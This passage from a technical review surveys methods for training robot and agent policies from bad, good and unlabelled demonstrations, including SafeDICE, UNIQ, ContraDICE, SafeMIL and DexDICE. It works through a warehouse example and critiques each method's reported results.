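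### Results on grids with lava

The first tests used six small grids, each with a goal and some cells of lava. Reaching the goal earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for a quicker route. Entering lava ended the episode with a reward of 0, the same as running out of time. Venuto and colleagues trained the demonstrators to enter the lava, and used several demonstrators when a grid had several lava cells to avoid. They ran each method with 20 random starting networks. The table gives the average number of frames, in thousands, that learners needed to reach 85 per cent success.

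| Grid | Avoidance, with VAE | Avoidance, simple averaging | Plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperFlower | 640 | 304 | 972 |
| SuperGrid | 162 | 106 | 178 |
| LavaAvoidance | 68 | 48 | 70 |
| LavaCrossing 1 | 842 | 855 | 891 |
| LavaCrossing 2 | 418 | 423 | 436 |
| ThinHallways | 26 | 37 | 27 |

In SuperFlower, avoidance with simple averaging cut the frames needed by 69 per cent. In ThinHallways it increased them by 36 per cent, and the VAE version was only slightly faster than plain PPO. Both versions needed 3 to 5 per cent fewer frames in the two LavaCrossing grids. Venuto and colleagues report that the method works best where the lava is in a separate area, such as a room with one entrance. This makes sense because the learner can then avoid the demonstrator without giving up any route to the goal.

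Simple averaging did much better than the VAE in three grids and much worse in one. The researchers conclude that the VAE, which needs retraining at every update, may be unnecessary when there are enough demonstrations.

The table gives no measure of spread, so it isn't clear whether the smaller differences are real. The avoidance figures are also for the best settings the researchers found, including the best $\beta$. Having an extra setting to tune gives a method more chances to do well. The counts appear to leave out the frames needed to train and record the demonstrators.

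A variant of PPO that guards against the worst outcomes needed 855,000 frames in SuperFlower, but in ThinHallways and LavaAvoidance it needed about as many frames as the VAE version. In the variant's tests, lava gave a penalty of −1 and did not end the episode, so the comparison is not exact.

All these figures measure speed. The evidence on safety is a set of maps of where the learners spent their time. In these maps, the policy learned through avoidance training stayed one cell further from the lava. Venuto and colleagues do not report how often learners entered the lava.

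### Results in 3D

The camera version was tested on three tasks. In Sidewalk, the learner had to follow a pavement to a red box, and the demonstrator walked in or beside the street. In FourRooms, the demonstrator went to a yellow box instead of the red one. In a T-shaped maze, the demonstrator went into the arm without the goal.

Learners with the bonus succeeded more often and needed fewer frames, and their results varied less. They also stayed off the road in Sidewalk and visited the wrong box less often in FourRooms. With some seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random events), plain PPO never learned the task but the version with the bonus did. Venuto and colleagues had tuned the shared settings to suit plain PPO, which makes the comparison fairer.

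The researchers caution that the size of the improvement depends on their random choice of 20 seeds. Sidewalk's layout also helps a learner that avoids the road. The road fills the whole left side of the world, and entering it ends the episode, so the learner has only a narrow pavement to search for the box. The maze similarly has only two arms, so a demonstrator that always picks the wrong one reveals where the goal is. The test is therefore weak evidence about tasks with many options.

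The method is best seen as the start of a line of work. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) also maximises the distance from a bad policy's occupancy, but it trains from recordings alone, compares state-action pairs and uses unlabelled data. Other methods add good demonstrations. The reasons for adding unlabelled data or good demonstrations become clear when a learner has only bad demonstrations.

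### Pure repulsion in three states

Imagine a warehouse with three places: the ramp, the edge of a loading dock, and the packing station. The bad demonstrator spends 0.6 of its time on the ramp, 0.1 at the dock edge and 0.3 at the packing station. Assume the learner can divide its time however it likes. If it spends all of it in one place, the KL divergence is $-\ln d_e(s)$ for that place:

| Learner spends all its time at | Divergence |
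|---|---|
| The ramp | 0.51 |
| The dock edge | 2.30 |
| The packing station | 1.20 |

No mixture scores higher than the dock edge, so a learner trained only on repulsion goes there, even if falling off the dock is worse than crashing on the ramp.

Task reward can correct this if $\beta$ is small enough. Suppose staying at the packing station full-time is worth +1 and staying at the dock edge full-time is worth −1. The learner then compares $1 + 1.20\beta$ with $-1 + 2.30\beta$, and prefers the dock edge once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.8. A designer who doesn't know about the dock cannot work out that limit.

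Training can also get stuck. A learner that spends all its time on the ramp has a divergence of 0.51. If it spends 1 per cent of that time at the dock edge instead, the divergence falls to 0.47. Every small move away from the ramp makes the score worse, although a large one would make it better, so a method that improves in small steps could leave the learner on the ramp.

This happens because KL divergence is convex, or bowl-shaped. Minimising it leads to the bottom of the bowl, while maximising it leads to one of several points on the rim. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* that the problem becomes convex again if training also pulls the learner towards good demonstrations at least as strongly as it pushes the learner away from bad ones.

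### Harmless places get the blame

Occupancy measures where the demonstrator spent its time, and most of that time may have been harmless. The tenth robot is on the ramp for 3 per cent of its shift. If it spends 20 per cent at the packing station, the objective pushes the learner away from the packing station more strongly than from the ramp. In some of the lava grids, the learner had to follow the demonstrator's path for a while before turning off towards the goal, and too large a $\beta$ would discourage it from following that path.

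One remedy is to blame the later part of a failed run more than the beginning. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, train a reward function in which step $t$ of a failed run of length $T$ has a target of $-w(t)$, where

$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - p_t)^t, \qquad p_t = \frac{\exp(\alpha t) - 1}{\exp(\alpha T) - 1},$$

and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the blame rises. For a run of ten steps with $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and almost 1 at step 9. Successful runs get the same weights with a positive sign. In two mazes with dead ends, this worked better than giving every step +1 or −1, especially in the harder maze.

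Blaming the later steps of a run works if the run ends soon after the mistake. But if a robot picks up the wrong bin at the start and then drives carefully for ten minutes to deliver it, most of the blame falls on the careful driving.

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, look for where a failed run went wrong. They train a network to estimate how far a task has progressed, using successful runs and copies of them spoiled at random points. The robot's policy then learns to imitate the segments of a failed run that the network estimates made clear progress, and to avoid those that made little or none. The method discards anything in between. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) instead compares attempts that share a beginning. Its model sometimes answers too early, and the method penalizes only the part of the wrong attempt after it branched off.

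### Places the demonstrator never went

If $d_e(s)$ is zero, the divergence is infinite as soon as the learner spends any time in state $s$. Estimates are rarely exactly zero, but a place with an estimated occupancy of one in a thousand still scores 6.9, far above the dock edge in the example. A place can be missing from the record because the bad demonstrator never happened to visit it, or because even that robot avoided it. The camera version has the same fault, since the learner earns the largest bonus for the least familiar images.

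The lava tests were unlikely to reveal this because Venuto and colleagues trained demonstrators to visit the lava they wanted learners to avoid. A harder test would be to include a lava cell that no demonstrator visits and count how often the learner enters it.

A learner is safer if it has some known behaviour to stay close to. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, train a policy to make bad actions less likely while keeping it near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In each state it maximises

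$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{bad}}\big[\ln \pi(a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

Let $b(a)$ be the share of bad examples that used action $a$. The best policy makes $\pi(a)$ proportional to $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - b(a)$, provided none of these values is negative. Suppose the reference policy takes the ramp half the time, takes the detour half the time, and never drives off the dock, and every bad example takes the ramp. With $\beta = 4$, the new policy takes the ramp a third of the time and the detour two-thirds of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it always takes the detour. In both cases it never drives off the dock, because the reference policy never does.

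With $\beta$ below 2, the formula gives the ramp a negative number and the objective has no maximum, so training can keep improving its score just by making the ramp less likely. In simulated control tasks, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from bad examples alone needed a $\beta$ above 1, and that without the KL term the policy could quickly collapse. On a robot stacking task, with data they had chosen to make the effect strong, imitating all the recordings earned a reward of 24, and adding repulsion from the bad ones raised it to 77.

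To prevent runaway repulsion, CARF stops pushing the policy away from a bad segment once the policy's error there is as large as its error on the useful segments of failed runs. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead recommends using collisions only to lower the estimated value of unsafe regions. The policy learns its actions from successful runs, because a collision does not show which action would have been right.

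### Someone has to label the demonstrator bad

The avoidance objective works the same way on any recordings. If a supervisor mistakenly labels a careful robot's log as bad, the objective steers the learner away from the detour and gives it the largest bonus on the ramp, where the careful robot never went.

Venuto and colleagues knew their demonstrators were bad because they had trained them to behave badly, although they describe their method as needing no explicit measure of danger. They suggest training autonomous vehicles with videos of poor driving, but someone would have to decide which driving was poor. UNIQ also needs a set of recordings already marked as undesirable. In their 2025 paper, Hoang and colleagues list the need for well-labelled good and bad demonstrations as a limitation.

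Detailed labels take more work and are less certain. *RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 124,354 robot runs, about 70 per cent of them failures. The simulator could record whether each run succeeded, but marking when and how a robot failed required an AI model, automated checks and human review, and only 29,500 runs have these labels. Two human reviewers agreed 92.5 per cent of the time, while the AI model's labels matched the human reference 82.2 per cent. The labels were still useful. Across five tasks, robots trained with penalties for predicted failures succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for robots whose reward covered only progress and success.

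A robot can also label its own attempts by checking whether the task succeeded. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to a robot's planned movements, score each result +1 or −1, and shift the policy towards the changes that worked and away from those that failed. Making only small changes keeps the search close to what the robot already does, and the method needs no supervisor to judge a demonstrator. But the robot has to carry out the failures itself, which is acceptable if it drops a cup but much less so if it crashes into the racking.

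## Combining bad demonstrations with good and unlabelled ones

A learner trained only to avoid bad behaviour can end up behaving worse, because it has no information about what to do instead. In the warehouse, recordings of the nine careful robots could supply that information, and the thousands of hours of ungraded logs from other sites might too. Most methods in this section train *offline*, meaning from recordings alone, so the learner does not crash while it learns. The methods differ in which recordings they need and what they assume about the ungraded ones.

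### Matching successes and differing from failures

In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson presented an early method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. It extends inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to data that include failed attempts. They point out that failures are often already available, for instance when a person learns a task by trial and error, and that some tasks are easier to fail on purpose than to do well.

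This kind of inverse reinforcement learning describes behaviour by *features*, such as bins delivered or seconds spent on oil, and treats reward as a weighted sum of them. The usual version looks for weights that make the learner's average features match the demonstrators'. Shiarlis and colleagues' version also makes the learner's features differ from those of the failures. Suppose successful robots average 12 bins and no time on oil per hour, while failed ones average 12 bins and 40 seconds on oil. The learner can match the successful robots and differ from the failed ones only by staying off the oil, which doesn't require delivering fewer bins.

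The problem is still convex, so training cannot get trapped in a poor local optimum. On simulated and real robot data, the method learned faster and generalised better than one that used only successes, especially when successes were few. But the designer has to think of the right features. If time on oil is not one of them, the two groups in the example look identical. The later methods avoid this by comparing occupancies, or by training a network to find the differences.

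### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad recordings

Sometimes there are no recordings that anyone has marked as good. SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues presented in 2023, needs only a few recordings labelled bad and a large unlabelled set. It treats the unlabelled set as a mixture of bad and acceptable behaviour, subtracts the bad part and imitates the rest. If $d_U$ is the occupancy of the unlabelled recordings, $d_B$ that of the bad ones, and $q$ the share of the mixture that is bad, the rest is

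$$d_{\text{rest}}(s,a) = \frac{d_U(s,a) - q\,d_B(s,a)}{1-q}.$$

To avoid estimating the occupancies directly, SafeDICE trains a classifier to tell bad recordings from unlabelled ones. Let $c$ be the probability it gives that a state-action pair came from the bad set. Then $d_B/d_U = c/(1-c)$, and the equation becomes a weight for each pair in the unlabelled data:

$$\frac{d_{\text{rest}}}{d_U} = \frac{1-(1+q)\,c}{(1-q)(1-c)}.$$

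*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) gives the formula in this form. The weight is 1 for a pair that is equally common in both sets ($c = 0.5$) and highest, at $1/(1-q)$, for a pair that never appears in the bad set. SafeDICE adjusts the weights to fit how the robot can move between states, then clones the unlabelled recordings with those weights.

Suppose that at one junction half the unlabelled recordings take the ramp, 30 per cent take the detour and 20 per cent drive along the edge of the loading dock. Every bad recording takes the ramp. With $q = 0.5$, subtraction removes the ramp completely and leaves 60 per cent detour and 40 per cent dock edge. The dock edge is also hazardous, and the learner now takes it twice as often as the unlabelled recordings do. The designer also has to choose $q$, and at 0.25 the learner would still take the ramp a third of the time.

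Hoang and colleagues make this objection in their UNIQ paper. They argue that if nobody knows the quality of the unlabelled data, what remains after the subtraction may not be worth imitating. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, add that SafeDICE assumes every unlabelled run is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe, whereas real runs often fall in between.

### UNIQ: a reward and a policy that cooperate

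UNIQ uses the same two sets of recordings but does not imitate the remainder. It looks for a reward $r$ that is low on the bad data and a policy $\pi$ that earns as much of that reward as it can:

$$\min_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{B}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

The first term is the average reward on the bad recordings, and the second is the learner's average reward. The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours policies that spread probability across actions, and the penalty $\psi(r)$ stops the rewards from growing without limit.

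In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the two searches compete. The reward changes to widen the gap between the expert and the learner, and the policy changes to close it. In UNIQ, both searches lower the same number. A simple penalty, $\psi(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum r^2$, shows how. For a given policy, the best reward for each state-action pair is then

$$r(s,a) = d_\pi(s,a) - d_B(s,a),$$

the learner's occupancy minus the bad demonstrator's. If the bad demonstrator divides its time 70 to 30 between the ramp and the detour, and the learner divides its time 20 to 80, the ramp's reward is −0.5 and the detour's is +0.5. The learner responds by using the ramp even less, which widens the gap between the two rewards. Putting the best reward back into the objective turns its reward terms into

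$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a) - d_B(s,a)\big)^2,$$

so minimising the objective means maximising the distance between the two occupancies. Hoang and colleagues prove the same for convex penalties in general, with a different measure of distance for each penalty.

A drawback of this cooperation is that the learner may settle into whatever it happened to do early in training, because the reward rises wherever the learner already goes and the bad demonstrator does not. The objective is neither convex nor concave, so different starting points could lead to different policies.

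In practice, UNIQ combines the two searches into one. It learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, and the best policy for those values has a simple form, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$. The values also determine the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Training therefore only has to search over $Q$.

The bad recordings are too few to give a good estimate of the first term, $\mathbb{E}_B[r]$, so UNIQ averages over the unlabelled recordings instead. It weights each pair by $\tau = d_B/d_U$, which it estimates with classifiers much as SafeDICE does. In the junction example, $\tau$ is 2 for the ramp and 0 for the other two routes, so each unlabelled trip down the ramp counts double and the other trips do not count. The weighted average is the same as the average over the bad recordings, but it uses many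 more samples.

Finally, UNIQ clones the unlabelled recordings, giving each action a weight of $e^{Q-V}$. The resulting policy is proportional to $\mu(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $\mu$ is how often the action appears in the unlabelled recordings. Hoang and colleagues state that the policy is proportional to $e^{Q}$ alone, and that in theory the quality of the unlabelled data does not affect the outcome, but that would be true only if every action appeared equally often. The factor $\mu$ protects the learner to some extent, because an action that nobody recorded gets no weight. But it also means that the objection to SafeDICE partly applies to UNIQ. Nothing in the bad recordings distinguishes the detour from the dock edge, so if $Q$ is the same for both, the learner chooses between them in the ratio of three to two, as SafeDICE does.

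### What UNIQ's safety costs in performance

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to goals or presses buttons and incurs a *cost* when it touches hazards. The unlabelled set for these results had 400 safe runs and 1,600 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the return (total task reward), then the cost.

| Task | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
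|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 |
| Car robot, goals | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 |
| Car robot, buttons | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 |

SafeDICE was barely safer than cloning everything, and in one task it was slightly less safe. UNIQ had by far the lowest cost in all four tasks, but its return in the button tasks was only about a third or a quarter of SafeDICE's. Hoang and colleagues explain that the unsafe runs in those tasks had much higher returns than the safe ones, so avoiding them left few ways to get a high return. With the car robot, UNIQ collected about 13 units of cost per unit of return, compared with about 9 for the other two methods, so its lower total cost came mainly from doing less.

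The quality of the unlabelled data mattered too. In the point robot's button task, UNIQ's cost rose from 12.2 when half the unlabelled runs were safe to 55.5 when one in 17 was. (The paper's text lists the amounts of safe data in the opposite order, but the costs of plain cloning make sense only in this one.)

More bad examples generally helped. As the labelled set grew from 25 bad runs to 500, costs tended to fall for every method, most of all for UNIQ. UNIQ even reached a lower cost than a clone trained only on safe runs. These figures come from the 2024 version of the work. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025), the version presented at NeurIPS, again reports that UNIQ consistently beats its rivals.

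### ContraDICE: a pull and a push together

If some recordings are known to be good, the learner can move towards them while it moves away from the bad ones. ContraDICE, the method in Hoang and colleagues' other 2025 paper, chooses the occupancy $d$ that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_B),$$

where $d_G$ is the good demonstrators' occupancy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Subtracting a convex function normally destroys convexity. Here, writing out the two divergences shows why it survives:

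$$(1-\alpha)\sum d \ln d \;-\; \sum d \ln d_G \;+\; \alpha \sum d \ln d_B.$$

The last two sums are linear in $d$, so they don't affect convexity. The first is convex as long as its multiplier, $1-\alpha$, is not negative, so the objective is convex for any $\alpha \le 1$. At $\alpha = 1$ the first sum disappears, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $\ln(d_G/d_B)$.

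If the learner could divide its time however it liked, the best occupancy for $\alpha < 1$ would be

$$d \;\propto\; d_G \left(\frac{d_G}{d_B}\right)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In this example, good demonstrators spend 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of their time in three places, and bad ones spend 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows how the learner divides its time as the push gets stronger.

| $\alpha$ | First place | Second place | Third place |
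|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula multiplies the good demonstrators' time in each place by $d_G/d_B$, which is 1, 3 and 1/3 for the three places. The first place has a multiplier of 1, but it still loses a third of its share because the second place's share triples before all the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. If the first place is a harmless stretch of aisle that every robot uses, the learner spends too little time there. This effect is weaker in a real warehouse, where a robot may have to cross the aisle to reach the detour. ContraDICE accounts for this by considering only occupancies that some policy could produce.

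The formula also exaggerates differences in rare behaviour. Suppose good demonstrators spend 1 per cent of their time in a charging bay, bad ones spend 0.01 per cent, and the two groups otherwise behave almost identically. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the bay's multiplier is 100, and the learner would spend about half its time there if nothing prevented it. With only a few good recordings, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

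Unlabelled recordings help here by acting as an anchor. Hoang and colleagues combine them with the good recordings into one large set with occupancy $d_U$, and rewrite the objective as

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U) - \mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\ln\frac{d_G}{d_U} - \alpha \ln\frac{d_B}{d_U}\right].$$

ContraDICE keeps the learner near behaviour that appears somewhere in the data and rewards it for resembling the good recordings more and the bad ones less. Classifiers again estimate the two ratios. The method replaces an exponential in the full objective with a linear lower bound to keep training stable, then clones the combined recordings with more weight on higher-value actions.

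### How much the bad recordings added

Hoang and colleagues tested ContraDICE on 18 data sets covering simulated walking, hand movements and kitchen tasks. Each had one good run, ten bad ones and a large unlabelled set that included 30 expert runs. They scored each method on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. These are the averages:

| Method | Recordings used | Score |
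|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Good only | 2.9 |
| Cloning | Unlabelled only | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, an earlier method | Good and unlabelled | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE without the push | Good and unlabelled | 78.8 |
| SafeDICE | Bad and unlabelled | 19.5 |
| ContraDICE | All three | 94.1 |

The bad recordings added about 15 points, the difference between the fourth and last rows. Without them, ContraDICE was already 22 points ahead of ReCOIL. The gain varied by task. The bad recordings raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 in one version of a task where a hand moves a ball, but added only 0.3 points in one version of door opening because the learner was already at the expert's level. ContraDICE performed well even with a single bad run, and improved with more.

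In the walking tasks, the bad runs came from random or half-trained policies, which are clumsy rather than dangerous. The main results for all the tasks include scores but no safety costs. The experiments therefore show that examples of poor performance can improve performance, but not that ContraDICE keeps a robot off the ramp. *DualCOIL*, presented at ICML 2026, has the same objective and convexity condition as ContraDICE.

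### Learning what made a bad run bad

A label on a whole run does not show which of its actions was dangerous. SafeMIL tries to work this out by learning a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. It uses *multiple instance learning*, a technique for data in which only groups of examples have labels.

SafeMIL draws a group, or *bag*, of $K$ bad runs and another of $K$ unlabelled runs. It adds up the estimated costs along each run, averages the totals within each bag and trains the cost network to give the bad bag the higher average. Comparing single runs would often be misleading, because an unlabelled run may be just as bad as a labelled one. If a share $p$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, the probability that a bag includes at least one of them is

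$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.1$, this is 10 per cent for a single run, 57 per cent for a bag of 8 and almost 100 per cent for a bag of 128, the size Burnwal and colleagues used. The learner then clones the unlabelled runs, giving each a weight that falls exponentially as its estimated cost rises.

Behaviour that is equally common in both bags does not help separate them, so harmless routine actions should receive little blame. But any behaviour found only in the bad runs can be blamed, even if it is harmless. If the tenth robot is also the only one that reverses out of its charger, reversing will look risky.

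SafeMIL's tests used 50 bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones for each task. The costs below are differences from the cost of a policy trained with full knowledge of rewards and costs, so zero means equally safe and a negative number means safer. The T-REX-WBC method compares runs one at a time.

| Task | Cloning everything | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
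| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point robot, circling | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point robot, goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

Burnwal and colleagues summarise this as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative, but results varied widely between tasks. SafeMIL was clearly the safest with all three speed limits, but in the circling task its cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC, and in the button task it was no safer than cloning everything. Its returns fell less than UNIQ's had, staying at or above 87 per cent of the fully informed policy's returns in every task.

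OSIL, by the same researchers, drops the assumption that unlabelled runs are either safe or unsafe. It also learns a cost from whole runs, but then trains a second network to predict the total future cost of an action. The policy learns to imitate the unlabelled runs, while training penalises the predicted future cost of its actions in the starting states. The penalty grows when the policy's actions seem more dangerous than the recorded ones. This can move the policy towards a safer action that nobody took, which a method that only reweights recordings cannot do. However, the cost network may be wrong about actions missing from its training data.

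Over the same six tasks, OSIL's average cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best alternative. Burnwal and colleagues also tested how it copes with worse labels, mainly in the circling task:

- **Fewer bad runs.** Cutting the number from 50 to 5 made OSIL gradually less safe, but it still did better than the other methods.
- **Wrong labels.** When 20 per cent of the "bad" runs were really ordinary unlabelled ones, OSIL again did better than the others. It got worse as the share of wrong labels rose towards half.
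- **Two meanings of bad.** When the bad set included runs that merely scored poorly as well as dangerous ones, none of the methods learned to be safe. The goal task gave the same result.

The third result matters most to anyone collecting data. An agent can score poorly in many ways, including standing still, going in circles and heading the wrong way, and a small set of bad demonstrations cannot cover them all. If a warehouse operator groups crashes, slow deliveries and flat batteries together as "bad runs", the robot may therefore learn nothing about crashes from them.

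### Safe but slow, fast but risky

Runs that are both safe and fast can be hard to collect, but it is often possible to get some of each separately. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, use the safe runs to decide where the learner may go and the fast ones to decide how it should behave there. If $d_F$ is the occupancy of the fast demonstrators and $d_S$ that of the safe ones, the learner solves

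$$\min_d D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_F) \quad \text{subject to } d(s,a) = 0 \text{ wherever } d_S(s,a) = 0.$$

Suppose fast robots spend 50 per cent of their time on the ramp, 40 per cent in the main aisle and 10 per cent in a slow lane, while safe robots spend 10 per cent in the aisle and 90 per cent in the slow lane. If the learner can divide its time freely, DexDICE rules out the ramp and keeps the fast robots' proportions elsewhere, giving 80 per cent aisle and 20 per cent slow lane. A learner that tried to match both groups equally would also avoid the ramp, but it would copy the safe robots' slowness too, spending 60 per cent of its time in the slow lane.

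With limited data, no one can be sure which state-action pairs the safe demonstrators would never visit. DexDICE therefore trains a classifier to compare safe recordings with unlabelled ones, and sets its threshold so that about 1 per cent of the safe demonstrators' own actions fall below it. Seo and colleagues prove that an ideal policy that stays above the threshold has a high probability of never visiting an unsafe region, under certain conditions, including that everything the safe demonstrators did was safe. The guarantee does not cover the policy that DexDICE actually trains, because that policy has some chance of producing any action.

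In 38 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each kind, DexDICE stayed within the cost limit in 31 and had the best return among the safe methods in 19. A version that matched the safe demonstrators' distribution stayed within the limit in 32 tasks but had the best return in only 9, so the improvement was in performance rather than safety. In a smaller set of tests, DexDICE performed poorly when it had only two safe runs, and when only 5 per cent of the fast runs were also safe.

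Seo and colleagues then drove a wheeled robot around obstacles by joystick, recording ten fast runs, ten cautious ones and 94 others. The robot trained with DexDICE reached its goal in all ten trials, took 17 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. A robot trained to imitate the cautious runs succeeded in eight of ten trials and took 36 seconds. With so few trials, the difference in successes could be due to chance, but the difference in speed is clear.

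### Using crashes only to judge values

If the recordings include rewards, a method can use crashes more simply. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* keeps collisions out of policy training but uses them in the value estimates that guide the policy. The policy imitates each successful action in proportion to $e^{A}$, where $A$ is the action's advantage. A successful run may squeeze past a post that other runs hit. Those collisions lower the estimated value of being near the post, so the policy imitates that part of the run less.

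The training data contained nine successful steps for every collision step. These are the average results over three simulated rooms:

| Training | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Values and policy from successes | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Values and policy from everything | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Values from everything, policy from successes | 85.3% | 10.9% |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. The collision rates in the second and fourth rows are 1.4 points apart, and each varied by between 1.6 and 2.7 points. For the last row, the researchers also reduced collisions to 1.5 per cent of the samples used for training values, whereas simple mixing would leave them at about 10 per cent. Some of the gain over the third row could therefore come from using fewer collisions rather than from keeping them out of the policy.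 In trials on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, only the robots with the full method completed the courses without hitting anything or getting stuck.

### Choosing by the data available

No study has compared all these methods on the same tasks, so the choice depends mostly on which recordings a designer has.

| Recordings available | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many good runs | Cloning the good runs | Whether bad runs add anything |
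| A few good, a few bad, many unlabelled | ContraDICE | Safety costs |
| A few bad, many unlabelled and mostly competent | SafeMIL if runs are clearly safe or unsafe, otherwise OSIL | Other hazards in the unlabelled runs |
| The same, where harm matters far more than output | UNIQ | How much of the task still gets done |
| Some safe and slow, some fast and risky | DexDICE | Whether the two kinds overlap |
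| Successes and crashes, with rewards | Crashes for values only | The share of crashes in training |

When the learner can practise in a good simulator, failed runs are useful even without successful ones. In *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, Wu and Cao (2025) train a network to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from recorded failures, and use this measure as an extra reward at each step. This helps in tasks that otherwise give a reward only at the end, and the method performed about as well as existing methods.

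The warehouse has nine careful robots, so its designer should clone their logs first and add the tenth robot's logs only if doing so reduces crashes in simulation. A designer who has only bad runs should try to collect a few good ones before choosing any of these methods. One labelled good run was enough in ContraDICE's tests, although the unlabelled data contained another thirty good runs.

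## Learning from agents that are partly wrong or want something else

The tenth robot crashes on the ramp, but its logs contain hundreds of correct turns between the racks and the junction. The cleaning robot's trips show where the oil is and how long each aisle takes to cross. A designer who labels either robot bad and trains the learner to differ from it wastes this information. An agent's behaviour depends on how the world works, the agent's goals and its skill. The learner can therefore use what the behaviour shows about the world even if the agent has different goals or lacks the right skills.

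*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated learners exploring a walled grid with four sites worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points. An expert was present for only the first ten of twenty episodes, and some learners tended to move towards it. After the expert left, the learners that had followed it without mapping the grid did worse than comparable lone learners, while followers that had built a map by recording where each move led kept improving. When the researchers then swapped the values of two sites, every learner with a map recovered, and those that had watched the expert ended up with more accurate values than lone learners. The expert was competent and the walls never moved, so the experiment shows only that knowledge of the layout remains useful when the goals change.

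### Sharing control with a flawed expert

If an agent shares the learner's aims but makes mistakes, the learner can follow it at first and use its own rewards to learn where to act differently. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), such an agent, called the expert, takes turns with the learner during training. In the warehouse example, the tenth robot's control program would sometimes steer the new robot in a simulator.

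1. The program divides each episode into blocks, of 100 steps in the main control tasks.
2. At the start of each block, a random draw gives control to the expert with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise to the learner. The expert's share $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.7.
3. On the expert's blocks, the learner trains to imitate the expert's actions.
4. On its own blocks, the learner trains on reward alone, using PPO. It can deviate from the expert here from the very beginning.
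5. The program compares the rewards that follow the two kinds of block and adjusts $\lambda$.
6. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, imitation stops and ordinary PPO continues.

Blocks make the comparison in step 5 possible. If control changed hands at every step, the result of each action would depend mostly on later actions by both agents, and the program could hardly tell which of them had caused a crash. The share moves in the direction

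$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \Gamma^j\big(Q(s_j,\text{expert}) - Q(s_j,\text{learner})\big)\Big] - c\,\sigma,$$

where $Q(s_j,\cdot)$ is the expected return if that agent controls the block starting in state $s_j$, and $\Gamma$ discounts later blocks. The last term is a charge for using the expert, with $\sigma$ measuring how much block results vary and $c$ set to 0.3. Without the charge, the expert would keep its share once the learner had merely drawn level. In tests with $c = 0$, this happened in 13 of 25 tasks and held learners at the expert's level.

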